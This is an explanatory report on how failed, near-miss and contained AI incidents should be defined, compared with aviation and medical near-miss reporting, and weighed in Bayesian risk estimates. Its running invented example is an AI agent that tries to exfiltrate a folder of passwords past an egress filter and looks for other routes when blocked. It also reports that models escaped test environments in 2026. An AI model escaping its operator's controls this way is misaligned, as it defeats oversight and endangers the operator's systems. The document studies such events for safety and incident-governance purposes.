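# How failed and near-miss AI incidents should count in risk assessment and public communication

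## What is a near miss, a failed attempt and a contained incident?

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry all collect reports of near misses, partly because they are far more common than accidents. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite one estimate from medicine that puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. AI developers now have close calls too. An AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to take actions on a computer as well as write text, may try to do something nobody authorised and fail. A person may ask a chatbot for help with a crime and not get it. People disagree about how much such an event should change an estimate of the risk from AI, partly because "near miss" covers events that have little in common.

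Two other terms overlap with "near miss". A failed attempt is a harmful or unauthorised action that an agent or a person tried to carry out but did not complete. A contained incident is an event in which something went wrong, but a safeguard, a person or luck stopped it before it caused serious harm. A single event can be all three, because "near miss" describes how the event turned out, "failed attempt" describes what the agent or person was doing, and "contained incident" describes how far the problem had gone before it was stopped.

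### One transfer, four endings

Take an invented case. A company is testing an AI agent inside a closed network. The agent has a programming task and instructions to stay inside the network. Halfway through, it tries to send a folder of files to a server on the internet. The folder contains working passwords for the company's other systems. No harm follows, and there are four possible reasons why:

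- The network has a filter on outgoing traffic, and the filter blocks the transfer.
- The agent finds a way past the filter but gets one letter of the address wrong, so the files go nowhere.
- The agent gets past the filter and gets the address right, but the server belongs to another company, whose security software refuses the files.
- The agent finds a gap in the filter, prepares the transfer, and then breaks off without sending anything.

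All four could appear in the log as the same entry, "transfer not completed, no data lost." Telling them apart requires answering three separate questions.

A blocked transfer may be an attempt or an accident. Suppose the agent was only saving its work, using a backup command that copies files to outside storage by default. The traffic and the block would look the same as if it had been trying to reach the outside server. After an accident, the company changes a setting and has little reason to expect a repeat, but an agent that was trying to reach the server may look for another way out next time. A transfer is an attempt if the agent chose its steps because they led outside, and we can judge that without a theory of what the agent wants. The best evidence is usually what it does when a step fails. An agent that starts testing other routes after the filter blocks it is not doing so by accident.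 In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads, and the attacker is the one making the attempt.

An older classification scheme in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported AI harms, has one field for whether harm happened or nearly happened and a separate one for the probable level of intent. Of 100 incidents, coders marked 15 as near misses, 41 as harm and 44 as unclear. On intent, they marked 72 as accidents, 24 as unclear and only 4 as deliberate or expected. Separating the fields is sensible, but the intent field concerns the people responsible for the system, so an agent that sends files out against everyone's expectations would presumably be classed as an accident, like the backup command.

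A barrier is anything that can keep an attempt, such as this transfer, from causing harm. It can be designed, human or accidental. The filter is a designed barrier, which the company owns, can test and will have in place for the next run. The typing error was just as effective, but nothing ensures that it will happen again. The security software belongs to the other company, and the next server the agent picks may have nothing like it. The agent's stopping on its own is the hardest barrier to judge, because it may result from training that would hold up in a thousand similar runs or from some detail of this one.

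Assessing a near miss means weighing the size of the possible harm together with the conditional probability of harm, which is the chance that harm would have followed given how far the event had already gone. The mistyped address was one letter away from sending the passwords to an outside server, where someone would still have had to notice and use them. If the folder had held made-up practice data, the agent's behaviour would have been just as worrying, but no harm would have been near, so the event would have been a failed attempt but not a near miss. The backup command with real passwords in the folder is a near miss without an attempt by anyone.

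### From hazard to harm

Wei and Heim, who reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries, rank reported events on a four-stage scale by how close they came to harm.

A hazard is a set of conditions or capabilities in a system that enables it to cause harm. In the invented case, the agent's skill at finding gaps in filters is a hazard. A situation is a hazard in a setting where it could do damage, such as the same agent in a network with real passwords and internet access. Wei and Heim describe situations as "incidents waiting to happen". In the third stage, the near miss, the system has acted on the world in a way that might have done damage but did not, "generally due to some circumstances beyond the system's control". Their example is a political deepfake that an AI system makes for a user and that social media platforms take down before it spreads. In a harm event,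 the system has caused harm. In the invented case, this would mean that somebody used the passwords.

Wei and Heim call hazards and situations "issues" because they are conditions, and they call near misses and harm events "incidents" because they are events. A company can discover an issue in advance by testing the model or by red-teaming it, which means having people attack it on purpose to expose its weaknesses. It learns of an incident only after the system has interacted with its environment and something has gone wrong or almost gone wrong.

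This scheme answers the third question well because it measures nearness to harm. It deliberately leaves out the first. Wei and Heim wanted a definition that covered misuse, human error and systems that work exactly as intended, and that included events both before and after a model's release. It therefore treats an attempt and an accident with the same outcome alike. The definition only partly answers the second question. The filter and the other company's software fit the phrase about circumstances beyond the system's control. The agent that stops by itself does not fit, and the agent's own typing error fits only loosely, though the word "generally" in the definition leaves room for both.

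### Near to harm, or near to losing control?

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published definitions that start from a different idea. The definitions are part of their voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which uses the US government's new term for AI, "super intelligence" (SI). The guidance followed a summer in which models at several AI companies escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations, as reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026).

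This guidance defines an SI control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition covers only measures that set the limits of the task or keep humans able to oversee it. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The actions "may or may not affect an external party". An SI control near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

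So Wei and Heim measure how near an event came to harm, and the agencies measure how near it came to a loss of control. The same transfer gets different labels:

| What happens to the transfer | Nearness to harm | Nearness to loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks it | Near miss | Control near-miss |
| The agent passes the filter and mistypes the address | Near miss | Control incident |
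| The agent passes the filter and the other company's software refuses the files | Near miss | Control incident |
| The agent finds a gap in the filter and breaks off | Doubtful, since nothing outside the agent stopped it | Control near-miss |
| The files arrive and somebody uses the passwords | Harm event | Control incident |

The two definitions give different results for the two middle rows, the mistyped address and the refused files. Nobody was harmed in either case, so both are near misses under the harm definition. But the agent broke through a control that the operator had set, so both are full incidents under the control definition. A company that uses the harm definition and announces "no incidents, two near misses" could be describing two control incidents.

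The classification in the filter row is uncertain. The agent had explicit instructions to stay inside the network, so it arguably compromised a policy as soon as it tried to leave, whether or not the filter held. The word "significant" also gives the operator some discretion. The older US definition of a cybersecurity incident, which NIST, NSA and CISA reproduce, includes an imminent threat of violating security policies. Under that definition, a blocked transfer could be both a cybersecurity incident and a control near-miss.

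Conversely, a harm event may not be a control incident. If a criminal tells the agent to steal the passwords and it does, Wei and Heim count that as a harm event because they include misuse. The agencies do not count it as a control incident, because the agent followed an instruction. They also exclude actions that result from a prompt injection, which they do not treat as the primary cause of a control incident. Because each definition covers events that the other excludes, there is no simple way to convert a count of one into a count of the other.

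The agencies consider harm when they grade the severity of a control incident, which they say depends partly on its effect on internal and external systems. But an event can be an incident without causing any harm. Their definition is therefore the better one for learning whether operators can keep control of their agents, and a poor one for counting damage. The term "near miss" is best kept for events that nearly caused harm, and "control near-miss" for what the agencies mean.

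Two other bodies define an incident differently. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reserves "AI incident" for events that lead to actual harm, and *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) places near misses under "AI hazard". The AI Incident Database accepts both harm and near harm, but its *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) counts near harm only where a factor independent of the system prevented the harm.

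Because of that last condition, the answer to the second question, about what stopped the event, determines whether the event can count as near harm. In the guide's examples, a dangerous robot that a worker disconnects from its power supply is near harm, but a robot that detects its abnormal movement and shuts down usually is not. By the same reasoning, the transfer that the other company's software refused looks like near harm. The transfer that the agent abandoned does not, and the one it sent to a wrong address probably doesn't either. The filter case is arguable, because the guide's idea of an AI system includes the operators and workflows around the model, so a filter that the testers built could count as part of the system. The guide's default is also not to count model errors that stay inside testing.

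Events that don't meet the database's test may still enter it as "issues". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced this category after a backlog of unrealised risks had built up in the review queue.

Definitions of an AI incident still differ on whether to include harm that could have happened but did not. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) list the boundary between a near miss and a realised incident among the field's unsolved questions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. They also ask how to count a recurring failure. This matters a good deal for software because a company can run thousands of copies of one agent on the same day.

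### What a failed attempt is evidence of

A few ideas from statistics and safety engineering are useful for judging how likely harm is next time, which we can't tell from a label. The invented agent can illustrate these ideas.

Exposure is the number of opportunities for an event to occur, measured in flights, patients, hours of operation or, for an agent, test runs. An agent that attempts one transfer in 20 runs is very different from an agent that attempts one in 2 million. A run in which the folder is empty or the agent has no means of sending anything offers no opportunity for a transfer, so it is not evidence that the agent is safe.

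Propensity is how often a system tries a given kind of action when it has the opportunity. Suppose an agent tries to send files out in 1 of every 1,000 runs, and a filter misses 1 in 100 of those attempts. Files would then get out in about 1 of every 100,000 runs, or about 100 times a year if there are 10 million runs a year. This estimate assumes that the filter catches later attempts as reliably as earlier ones, which is optimistic if the agent keeps looking for gaps.

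The company does not know these figures and has to infer them from what it observes. It can do this using the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is true. Suppose some of the staff think the agent tries to send files out in 1 run of every 100, and others think 1 in 10,000. They pick one run at random and find an attempt. An attempt is 100 times more probable under the higher rate, so the likelihood ratio is 100. This multiplies the odds the staff previously gave the higher rate by 100, so that rate becomes 100 times more probable than the lower one only if they had considered the two equally probable.

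Suppose one group thinks the filter stops 99 attempts in 100, and another thinks it stops 90. The blocked transfer was 99 per cent probable on the first view and 90 per cent probable on the second, a ratio of only 1.1. It is therefore very weak evidence about the filter, even though it is strong evidence about the agent's propensity to attempt such transfers.

The number of runs examined changes this arithmetic. If the staff know only that there was at least one attempt in 10,000 runs, the ratio drops from 100 to about 1.6, because at least one attempt was almost certain on the gloomier view of the agent and about 63 per cent probable on the other. Outsiders who are told that an agent once tried to leave its network, but not how many runs the testers examined, cannot tell which of these ratios applies.

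Calibration is the match between how probable people think events are and how often they occur. A forecaster who gives many events a 10 per cent chance is well calibrated at that level if about one in ten of them happens. This is easy to check for daily weather forecasts, but catastrophes are too rare for such a check, so people are tempted to use near misses instead.

People can misuse that substitute in two opposite ways. One is to treat a failed attempt as proof of safety, reasoning that the system works because the files did not get out. If the filter blocked the transfer, this is partly right, although one block is weak evidence that the filter will stop the next attempt. If the agent mistyped the address, it is false, because the company's barrier had already failed. In both cases, the company has also learned that the agent will try to send files out, and this reasoning ignores that.

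The other error is to treat a failed attempt as equal to a catastrophe, which ignores the barriers between the two. If the filter really does stop 99 attempts in 100, a blocked attempt should count for roughly a hundredth of a completed transfer in an estimate of damage. An attempt that failed because the agent mistyped the address should count for far more. If the agent gets the address wrong once in 50 tries, the other 49 transfers go through, so the failed one is nearly as alarming as a success. Even a completed transfer leads to a catastrophe only if somebody finds the passwords and they give access to something important.

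## What have medicine and aviation learned from near-miss reports?

On 1 December 1974, the pilots of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control as they approached Dulles Airport in Virginia. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for passing the warning on to pilots elsewhere, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

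The pilots of the earlier flight were alive to explain what they had misunderstood, which is one reason safety fields collect near misses. Near misses also far outnumber accidents, so a pattern can become visible before anyone dies. Barach and Small, in *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps* (2000), reviewed reporting systems outside medicine and found further advantages. A near miss shows how people recovered from an error, which a fatal accident usually can't. Reporting one carries less legal risk. It also leaves less room for hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was predictable once we know it.

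### How the aviation system works

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded to the crash by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their certificates, and it recognised that this would discourage them from trusting the system, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots or airlines, to run the system.

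Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else involved in a flight can send in a report. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, typically retired or experienced aviation staff, read each report within five working days. They combine reports about the same event into one record and may phone the reporter to clarify details. They then remove everything that could identify the reporter, send back the part of the form with the reporter's name on it as proof of reporting, and destroy the original. Reports that merit full analysis go into a public database.

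If a report describes a continuing hazard, the analysts alert whoever can fix it, but NASA cannot order a correction itself. In 2023, for example, they issued an alert about a holding pattern, the circuit that waiting aircraft fly, near Gipper in the Midwest. The pilots' and controllers' charts showed it running in different directions, and the FAA replied that it was having the charts corrected.

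Reporters get limited immunity in return. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or a suspension if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation or of learning about it.

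A separate regulation, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* rule, bars the agency from using the reports as evidence for enforcement, again with an exception for accidents and crimes. The protection therefore covers close calls but not accidents.

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now usually receives more than 10,000. The total has passed 2.3 million, and NASA has issued about 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. These figures are a poor measure of how safe flying is. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against treating the reports as a statistically valid sample, since people choose whether to send them. Annual reports fell 39 per cent, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, but far fewer aircraft were flying in the first year of the pandemic, so the fall doesn't show that flying became safer. An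 increase is just as hard to interpret, because it could come from more hazards, more flights or more willingness to report.

### Why hospitals struggled to copy it

Hospitals tried to adopt this model around 2000. About a decade later, the physician Robert Wachter wrote in *Another Look* that ASRS had played a central part in aviation's safety record, but that medicine's "unquestioning embrace" of incident reporting was a mistake.

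One problem is underreporting. Barach and Small cite estimates that between 50 and 96 per cent of adverse events, meaning injuries caused by medical care, go unreported. At those rates, 100 reports could represent anywhere from 200 to 2,500 events. If a hospital's staff began reporting 8 per cent of events instead of 4 per cent, its count would double even if its care stayed the same. Reporting in aviation can be much more complete, at least for some events. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA. But a bird strike often leaves a dent and is rarely anyone's fault, whereas reporting a wrong dose may mean admitting an error that nobody else noticed.

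Hospital staff have reasons not to report near misses. Barach and Small list fear of reprisals and lawsuits, higher malpractice premiums, extra work and doubt that reporting achieves anything. Many of the medical reporting systems they found took anonymous, one-way reports. Anonymity protects the reporter, but it prevents analysts from calling to ask what happened next, as ASRS analysts can.

Hospitals also disagree about what to report. *Improving Healthcare-System Safety through Near Misses* (2022) notes that English health care has several definitions of a near miss that differ in practice. Some require that somebody prevented the incident. Under those definitions, it counts as a near miss if a pharmacist catches a wrong prescription, but not if a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug and the patient happens to tolerate it. The second event may be more worrying, because every safeguard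 failed and only luck prevented harm.

US railways, like medicine, have copied aviation's reporting system with less success. Wei and Heim describe a railway system, also run by NASA, that only 23 of about 800 companies had joined by 2022. NASA's independence was evidently not enough to persuade most companies to join.

### Why a fixed ratio is unsafe

People who count near misses often want to convert them into an estimate of serious accidents. The best-known attempt comes from H. W. Heinrich, who had spent years in the insurance industry and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. From insurance claims, Heinrich estimated that of every 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and 1 causes a disabling injury. Others have since produced very different figures, several of which Wright (2002), in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, brings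 together:

| Estimate | Serious event | Less serious events for each one |
|---|---|---|
| Heinrich, insurance claims | Disabling injury | 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury |
| Bird, 1.75 million reports from 297 companies | Serious or disabling injury | 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 incidents without visible damage |
| Skiba, West German work accidents | Death | About 70,000 near accidents |
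| Barach and Small, review for medicine | Adverse event | 3 to 300 near misses |
| Hospital study cited by Wei and Heim | Major harm | More than 18 cases of minor harm and more than 82 without harm |

Part of the disagreement comes from what each person counted. A death is rarer than a disabling injury, and "near accident" can be defined as broadly as the counter likes. But the ratio would vary even if everyone used the same definitions, because some hazards rarely cause minor injuries. Wright gives the example of railway maintenance workers, who tend either to have a near miss or to die.

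The fifth edition of Heinrich's own book, written with Dan Petersen and Nestor Roos and published in 1980, made the same point with US injury figures. Handling materials accounted for 25 per cent of temporary total disabilities but only 6 per cent of deaths and permanent total disabilities. Electricity accounted for a negligible share of the temporary disabilities but 13 per cent of the deaths and permanent disabilities. A safety campaign that halved accidents from handling materials would therefore greatly improve the injury total without reducing the danger of electrocution. It would prevent about one in eight of the temporary disabilities but only about 3 in 100 of the deaths and permanent disabilities.

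Deaths and minor accidents do often fall together. The 1980 edition also reported that the frequency of US work injuries had dropped by 80 per cent in 40 years, while deaths and permanent total disabilities had dropped by 67 per cent. It presented this as a disappointment, but Wright reasonably replies that it looks like a substantial connection. Still, the ratio was not fixed. On those figures, an injury at the end of the period was about 1.65 times as likely to cause death or permanent total disability as one at the start, so using the old ratio to predict deaths from the new injury count would have given too low a number.

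Oil-industry statistics that Wright takes from the researcher Jop Groeneweg support the same conclusion. Injuries serious enough to keep the worker off work had a correlation of 0.66 with deaths, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The correlation was only 0.47 for milder injuries, after which the worker moved to other duties. Some of these milder cases reflected a manager's decision about who could do which job as much as anything that had happened on the rig.

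### Do near misses and accidents have the same causes?

Near misses could still be useful without a stable ratio of near misses to accidents. If the two have the same causes, fixing the causes of near misses should prevent some accidents. Heinrich also proposed this idea, called the common-cause hypothesis. Barach and Small assume it when they write that only "the presence or absence of recovery mechanisms" decides how an event ends.

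Heinrich's evidence was thin. It consisted of 50,000 accidents, each assigned a single cause, apparently by Heinrich himself. Wright argued that nobody had tested the hypothesis properly since, because researchers kept confusing it with the ratio. Wright set out to test it with records from one UK railway company. A shorter version of the results later appeared as Wright and van der Schaaf (2005), *Near Miss Versus Accident Causation in the UK Rail Industry*.

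The records covered 240 incidents, of which 17 had caused death or injury, 25 had caused damage and 198 were near misses. Some came from the company's own investigations and others from a confidential scheme in which drivers reported problems and gave interviews. Wright assigned 750 codes to the incidents from a list of 21 causes, which ranged from lapses of attention to poor procedures. In a trial on 14 incidents, two trained coders agreed on 78 per cent of their codes. Wright then compared each cause's share of the total across the three levels of severity. Raw counts would have been misleading, because investigators examine deaths more thoroughly. The fatal and injury cases averaged 4.6 causes each, against 2.9 for the near misses.

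Of the 21 causes, 18 showed no significant difference between the three levels. The exceptions were training, procedures and "knowledge-based" errors, which people make when they have to reason through an unfamiliar situation. All three made up a larger share of the causes of deaths and injuries than of near misses. Wright called these results "qualified support" for the hypothesis.

With only 17 serious incidents, the study could easily have missed real differences, so its failure to find them does not show that none exist. Wright also used a strict threshold for significance, which is correct when making many comparisons but makes differences harder to detect. Differences in two of the four broad groups of causes, technical faults and a middle group that includes training and maintenance, would have been significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold. A railway that worked only on the most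 frequent causes of its near misses would probably pay too little attention to training.

A later test supported the hypothesis more clearly. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) looked at Dutch trains that had passed a signal at danger and found the same patterns of causes in accidents and near misses. These events are more alike, which may explain why their causes matched better. The hypothesis seems strongest when the near miss and the accident are versions of the same event, like the two flights towards Dulles, and weakest when someone pools everything that went wrong in a company.

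### Counting the women who almost died

In maternity care, the World Health Organization (WHO) defines a near miss as a woman who nearly died of a complication during pregnancy, in childbirth or within 42 days of the end of the pregnancy, but survived. The WHO identifies these cases by signs of organ failure, rather than by a doctor's impression alone. *Maternal mortality* (Heitkamp, Meulenbroek and colleagues, 2021) lists the criteria, which include cardiac arrest, a coma lasting at least 12 hours, dialysis for acute kidney failure and a transfusion of five or more units of blood.

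The method then calculates a mortality index, which is the number of deaths as a percentage of deaths and near misses combined. Suppose two hospitals each have 100 women in this much danger in a year. In the first, 5 die and 95 survive, for an index of 5 per cent. In the second, 20 die and 80 survive, for an index of 20 per cent. The first hospital has more near misses because it saves more of the women in danger.

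This reverses the usual reading of a near miss as a failure. It works because the index separates how often women fall dangerously ill from how often they die once they are ill (the conditional probability of harm), while a plain count mixes the two. A rise in near misses is bad news if more women are falling dangerously ill, but good news if the same number are falling ill and fewer of them are dying.

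The WHO's Multicountry Survey on Maternal and Newborn Health used the method in hospitals in 29 countries in 2010 and 2011. Among about 314,600 women, researchers counted 2,538 near misses and 486 deaths, an index (deaths as a share of the two combined) of 16 per cent. The survey followed women for at most seven days after the birth, so it left out later deaths. In countries with high maternal mortality, two to three times as many women died as the severity of their conditions would predict, even though most had received the recommended treatments. Researchers have also used the records to look for what helps, and the title of one paper gives its finding: *Provision of intensive care to severely ill pregnant women is associated with reduced mortality*.

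The index is less reliable for a single hospital. *A cross sectional study of maternal 'near-miss' cases in major public hospitals* reports 71 near misses and 6 deaths at four hospitals in Egypt, Lebanon, Palestine and Syria. The index was 8.6 per cent at the Egyptian hospital and 14.3 per cent at the Syrian one. With only six deaths across the four hospitals, one more or one fewer could have changed which of the two had the higher index. Both hospitals were also large referral centres, which receive women who are already very ill.

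Undetected near misses also distort the index. Several of the WHO's criteria depend on laboratory tests or on having enough blood to transfuse. A poor hospital may have neither, so it still counts its deaths but fails to identify some of its near misses. If a hospital with 10 deaths and 90 near misses can identify only 40 of those near misses, its index doubles from 10 to 20 per cent although the care is the same. About half of the 69 studies that Heitkamp and colleagues reviewed, from 26 middle-income countries, recommended adapting the criteria for this reason, but hospitals that adapt them in different ways are harder to compare.

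### Does reporting prevent harm?

There is little direct evidence that near-miss reporting reduces accidents. NASA reasonably calls the number of accidents that ASRS has prevented "unknowable", since there is no comparable air traffic system without reporting to measure against. Barach and Small interviewed directors of reporting systems, who believed that their systems worked and were worth the money, but the directors were not neutral. The case for near-miss reporting rests mainly on individual repairs, such as the corrected charts, and on broader changes that ASRS reports helped bring about, such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary talk and tasks during critical stages of a flight.

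Wei and Heim cite one measured effect, which comes from data breach reporting. US state laws that required companies to report breaches to the state's attorney general cut identity theft complaints by about 10 per cent on average. But those laws cover breaches that have already happened, not near misses, and they may work by making companies afraid of exposure. The result is therefore weak evidence about a confidential system that promises not to punish anyone.

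Near-miss reports prevent accidents only if someone acts on them. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. Investigators found thousands of earlier occasions when helicopters and commercial aircraft had come unsafely close near the airport, according to Claims Journal's *'Systemic' Flaws Led to Fatal Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026). One of these, in 2013, happened in the same location as the collision. It led to a working group that recommended moving or removing the helicopter route, but the FAA did neither, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. The United States has one of the world's most admired near-miss reporting systems, and this warning was far more specific than most.

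The same accident shows how warnings can become too common to be useful. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) presents the analysis of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such accidents. The tower had an alarm for aircraft on conflicting paths, and in the half hour before the collision it could be heard in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions. Earlier research had estimated that 81 to 87 per cent of such alarms are a nuisance. The alarm looked and sounded the same whether the conflict was trivial or deadly. Controllers and pilots had also become used to an arrangement that kept working, as do many people who live with close calls.

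### What carries over to AI

The parts of the aviation system that depend on people should transfer best to AI. Like a pilot who has misread a chart, an engineer who has seen an AI agent get past a filter is more likely to report it to an independent body that can keep names secret. Shrishak has proposed a reporting system for AI on this model, though Wei and Heim doubt that competing developers would share enough for it to work. The collision in Washington suggests that someone should also have to respond to each serious warning, either by fixing the problem or by explaining why they won't.

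The statistics transfer less well to AI. Hospitals count births, so Heitkamp and colleagues could report a median of 15.9 near misses per 1,000 live births in lower-middle-income countries and 7.8 in upper-middle-income ones. An outsider who reads about a single escape by an AI agent doesn't know how many opportunities there were for one, and so can't calculate a rate.

Aviation and childbirth also change slowly. A chart can mislead pilots until someone redraws it, and haemorrhage remains the same danger from year to year. AI companies replace their models every few months and change the tools and permissions around them even more often. A near miss in the spring may involve a model that nobody uses by autumn, and several months without incidents may only reflect the use of a model less capable than its successor.

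In one way, the common-cause hypothesis should hold better for AI than for railways. Thousands of copies of one model share whatever disposition led one of them to try to leave its network, while train drivers differ in training and habits. But another copy may well try a different route, so fixing the gap that one near miss exposed could leave that disposition in place.

An index like the mortality index would be useful for AI. It would measure how often serious harm followed when an agent escaped its operator's first control. This would separate the frequency of escapes from how well the remaining barriers work. But the WHO's index draws on hundreds of deaths, and there has so far been no AI catastrophe. If 20 comparable escapes had all ended harmlessly, the index would be zero, but a true risk of nearly 14 per cent per escape would still produce that result about one time in 20.

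## How much should one failed attempt change an estimate of risk?

The expected rate of harm from an AI agent is how often it attempts something harmful multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. A failed attempt raises our estimate of how often the agent tries, because we learn that it does try such things, and lowers our estimate of the chance of success, because we learn that an attempt can fail. The expected rate of harm can therefore go up or down, depending mostly on which of the two we knew less about beforehand.

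### A worked example

In the example of the invented company whose agent tries to send files out of a closed network, each completed transfer counts as one harm. The company has little experience with its new agent, and its best guess is that the agent attempts a transfer once in 10,000 runs. It has no idea whether an attempt would succeed, so it puts the chance at one half. It therefore expects one harm in 20,000 runs, or 0.05 harms per 1,000 runs.

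The company also has to state how sure it is of these guesses, because that affects how far new evidence should move them. Statisticians do this with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what someone believes before seeing the evidence. The gamma distribution is a convenient prior for a rate, such as attempts per run. Two numbers define it, and we can read them as a count of attempts and the number of runs in which they occurred. The company's prior carries as much information as observing one attempt in 10,000 runs. This is very little evidence, so the prior is broad, with a 95 per cent chance that the true rate lies between about 1 in 400,000 runs and 1 in 2,700.

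The beta distribution is the usual choice for the chance of success, and we can read its two numbers as counts of past successes and failures. The company uses Beta(1,1), which is equivalent to one past success and one past failure and treats every chance from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely.

To update, the company simply adds what it observes to these counts. Suppose it runs the agent another 1,000 times.

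- If the agent attempts nothing, the count is one attempt in 11,000 runs and the chance of success is still one half. The estimate falls to 0.045 harms per 1,000 runs.
- If the agent makes one attempt and fails, the count is two attempts in 11,000 runs, and one success in three tries. The estimate rises to 0.061.
- If the agent makes one attempt and succeeds, the count is again two attempts in 11,000 runs, but with two successes in three tries. The estimate rises to 0.121.

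The failure is therefore bad news, though much less so than a success would be. That result depends on what the company knew at the start. Suppose its security staff had already tested twenty similar transfers and ten got through. The prior for success is now Beta(10,10), which still has an average of one half but puts the true chance between about 29 and 71 per cent. A failed attempt then raises the estimate to 0.087, almost as much as a success would. The staff already knew that roughly half of all attempts succeed, so the estimate rises mainly because the agent made an attempt, and its outcome adds little.

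Now suppose the company has run the agent a million times and its logs show 100 attempts, but nobody recorded how any of them ended. One more attempt is unsurprising, but its failure is the first evidence about whether attempts succeed, so the estimate drops to 0.034.

| What the company knew beforehand | No attempt in 1,000 runs | One failed attempt | One success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little about either number | 0.045 | 0.061 | 0.121 |
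| A good deal about the chance of success | 0.045 | 0.087 | 0.095 |
| A good deal about the rate of attempts | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.067 |

All three companies started with the same estimate, 0.05 harms per 1,000 runs.

### When a failure is bad news

There is a simple rule behind the table. Let a be the number of attempts that the company's estimate of the attempt rate is worth, and let n be the number of tries that its estimate of the success chance is worth. For the new agent, a is 1 and n is 2. Compared with the same number of runs without any attempt, one failed attempt multiplies the expected rate of harm by:

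(1 + 1/a) ÷ (1 + 1/n)

This factor is greater than 1 whenever a is smaller than n, so a failed attempt raises the risk estimate if the company knew less about how often the agent tries than about how often its attempts succeed. The factor is 2 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.33, for the new agent and 1.01 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67, for the agent with 100 logged attempts. A successful attempt always raises the risk estimate, because it increases both the estimated rate of attempts and the estimated chance that an attempt succeeds.

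The rule compares a failed attempt with no attempt. Whether the estimate rises above its starting point also depends on the number of runs. If the new agent makes its one failed attempt over 10,000 further runs instead of 1,000, the estimate falls from 0.050 to 0.033, because the company expected one attempt in that many runs and this one failed. With no attempt in those runs, the estimate would have fallen further, to 0.025. A company can therefore be right to find the same failed attempt reassuring compared with its forecast and worrying compared with a period with no attempts.

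A long enough period without an attempt can lower a risk estimate substantially. A thousand runs without an attempt lower the estimate for the new agent by only 9 per cent, but 100,000 cut it to about an eleventh of its starting value.

Each additional failure raises the estimate by less than the one before. If the new agent fails ten times in 1,000 runs, the estimate reaches 0.083, still below the 0.121 that a single success would produce. No number of failures can raise it above 0.091, because each one is evidence both that the agent keeps trying and that its attempts don't work. This is hard to accept for an agent that may be learning from its failures, a possibility the calculation leaves out.

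The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, occur at a steady rate, and all have the same chance of success and the same consequences. It assumes that the company notices every attempt, although a skilful success is probably harder to notice than a clumsy failure. It estimates how often an agent tries separately from how often it succeeds, although a more capable agent might do both more often. Because the result is an average, an estimate of 0.061 still allows a small chance that the true rate is much higher.

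### Several barriers in a row

The company can learn more if it splits the chance of success into stages. For a transfer to succeed, the agent has to get past the filter, write the address correctly and get past the server owner's security software. If the company knows nothing about any of the three stages and gives each an even chance, it should expect one attempt in eight to succeed. Its starting estimate is then 0.0125 harms per 1,000 runs.

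After another 1,000 runs with no attempt, the estimate is 0.011. If the filter stops an attempt, it is 0.015. If the agent gets past the filter but mistypes the address, it is 0.020, and if the other company's software refuses the files, it is 0.027. If the transfer is completed, it is 0.054. Among the failed attempts, each barrier the agent gets past raises the estimate by a third, because the company has learned that the barrier can fail. The company also gains confidence in the barrier that held, but it learns nothing about barriers the agent never reached.

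A reader can't tell from the log entry "transfer not completed" whether the risk estimate should be 0.015 or 0.027. Both figures also assume that the barriers fail independently. An agent that can beat the filter may be better than average at beating the next barrier, in which case the calculation understates the risk implied by getting past the filter.

### How nuclear regulators score a close call

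Nuclear regulators face a harder version of this problem because serious accidents are very rare. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s Accident Sequence Precursor programme reviews events at power plants and estimates how close each one came to damaging a reactor's core. A precursor is an event that completes part of the path to an accident.

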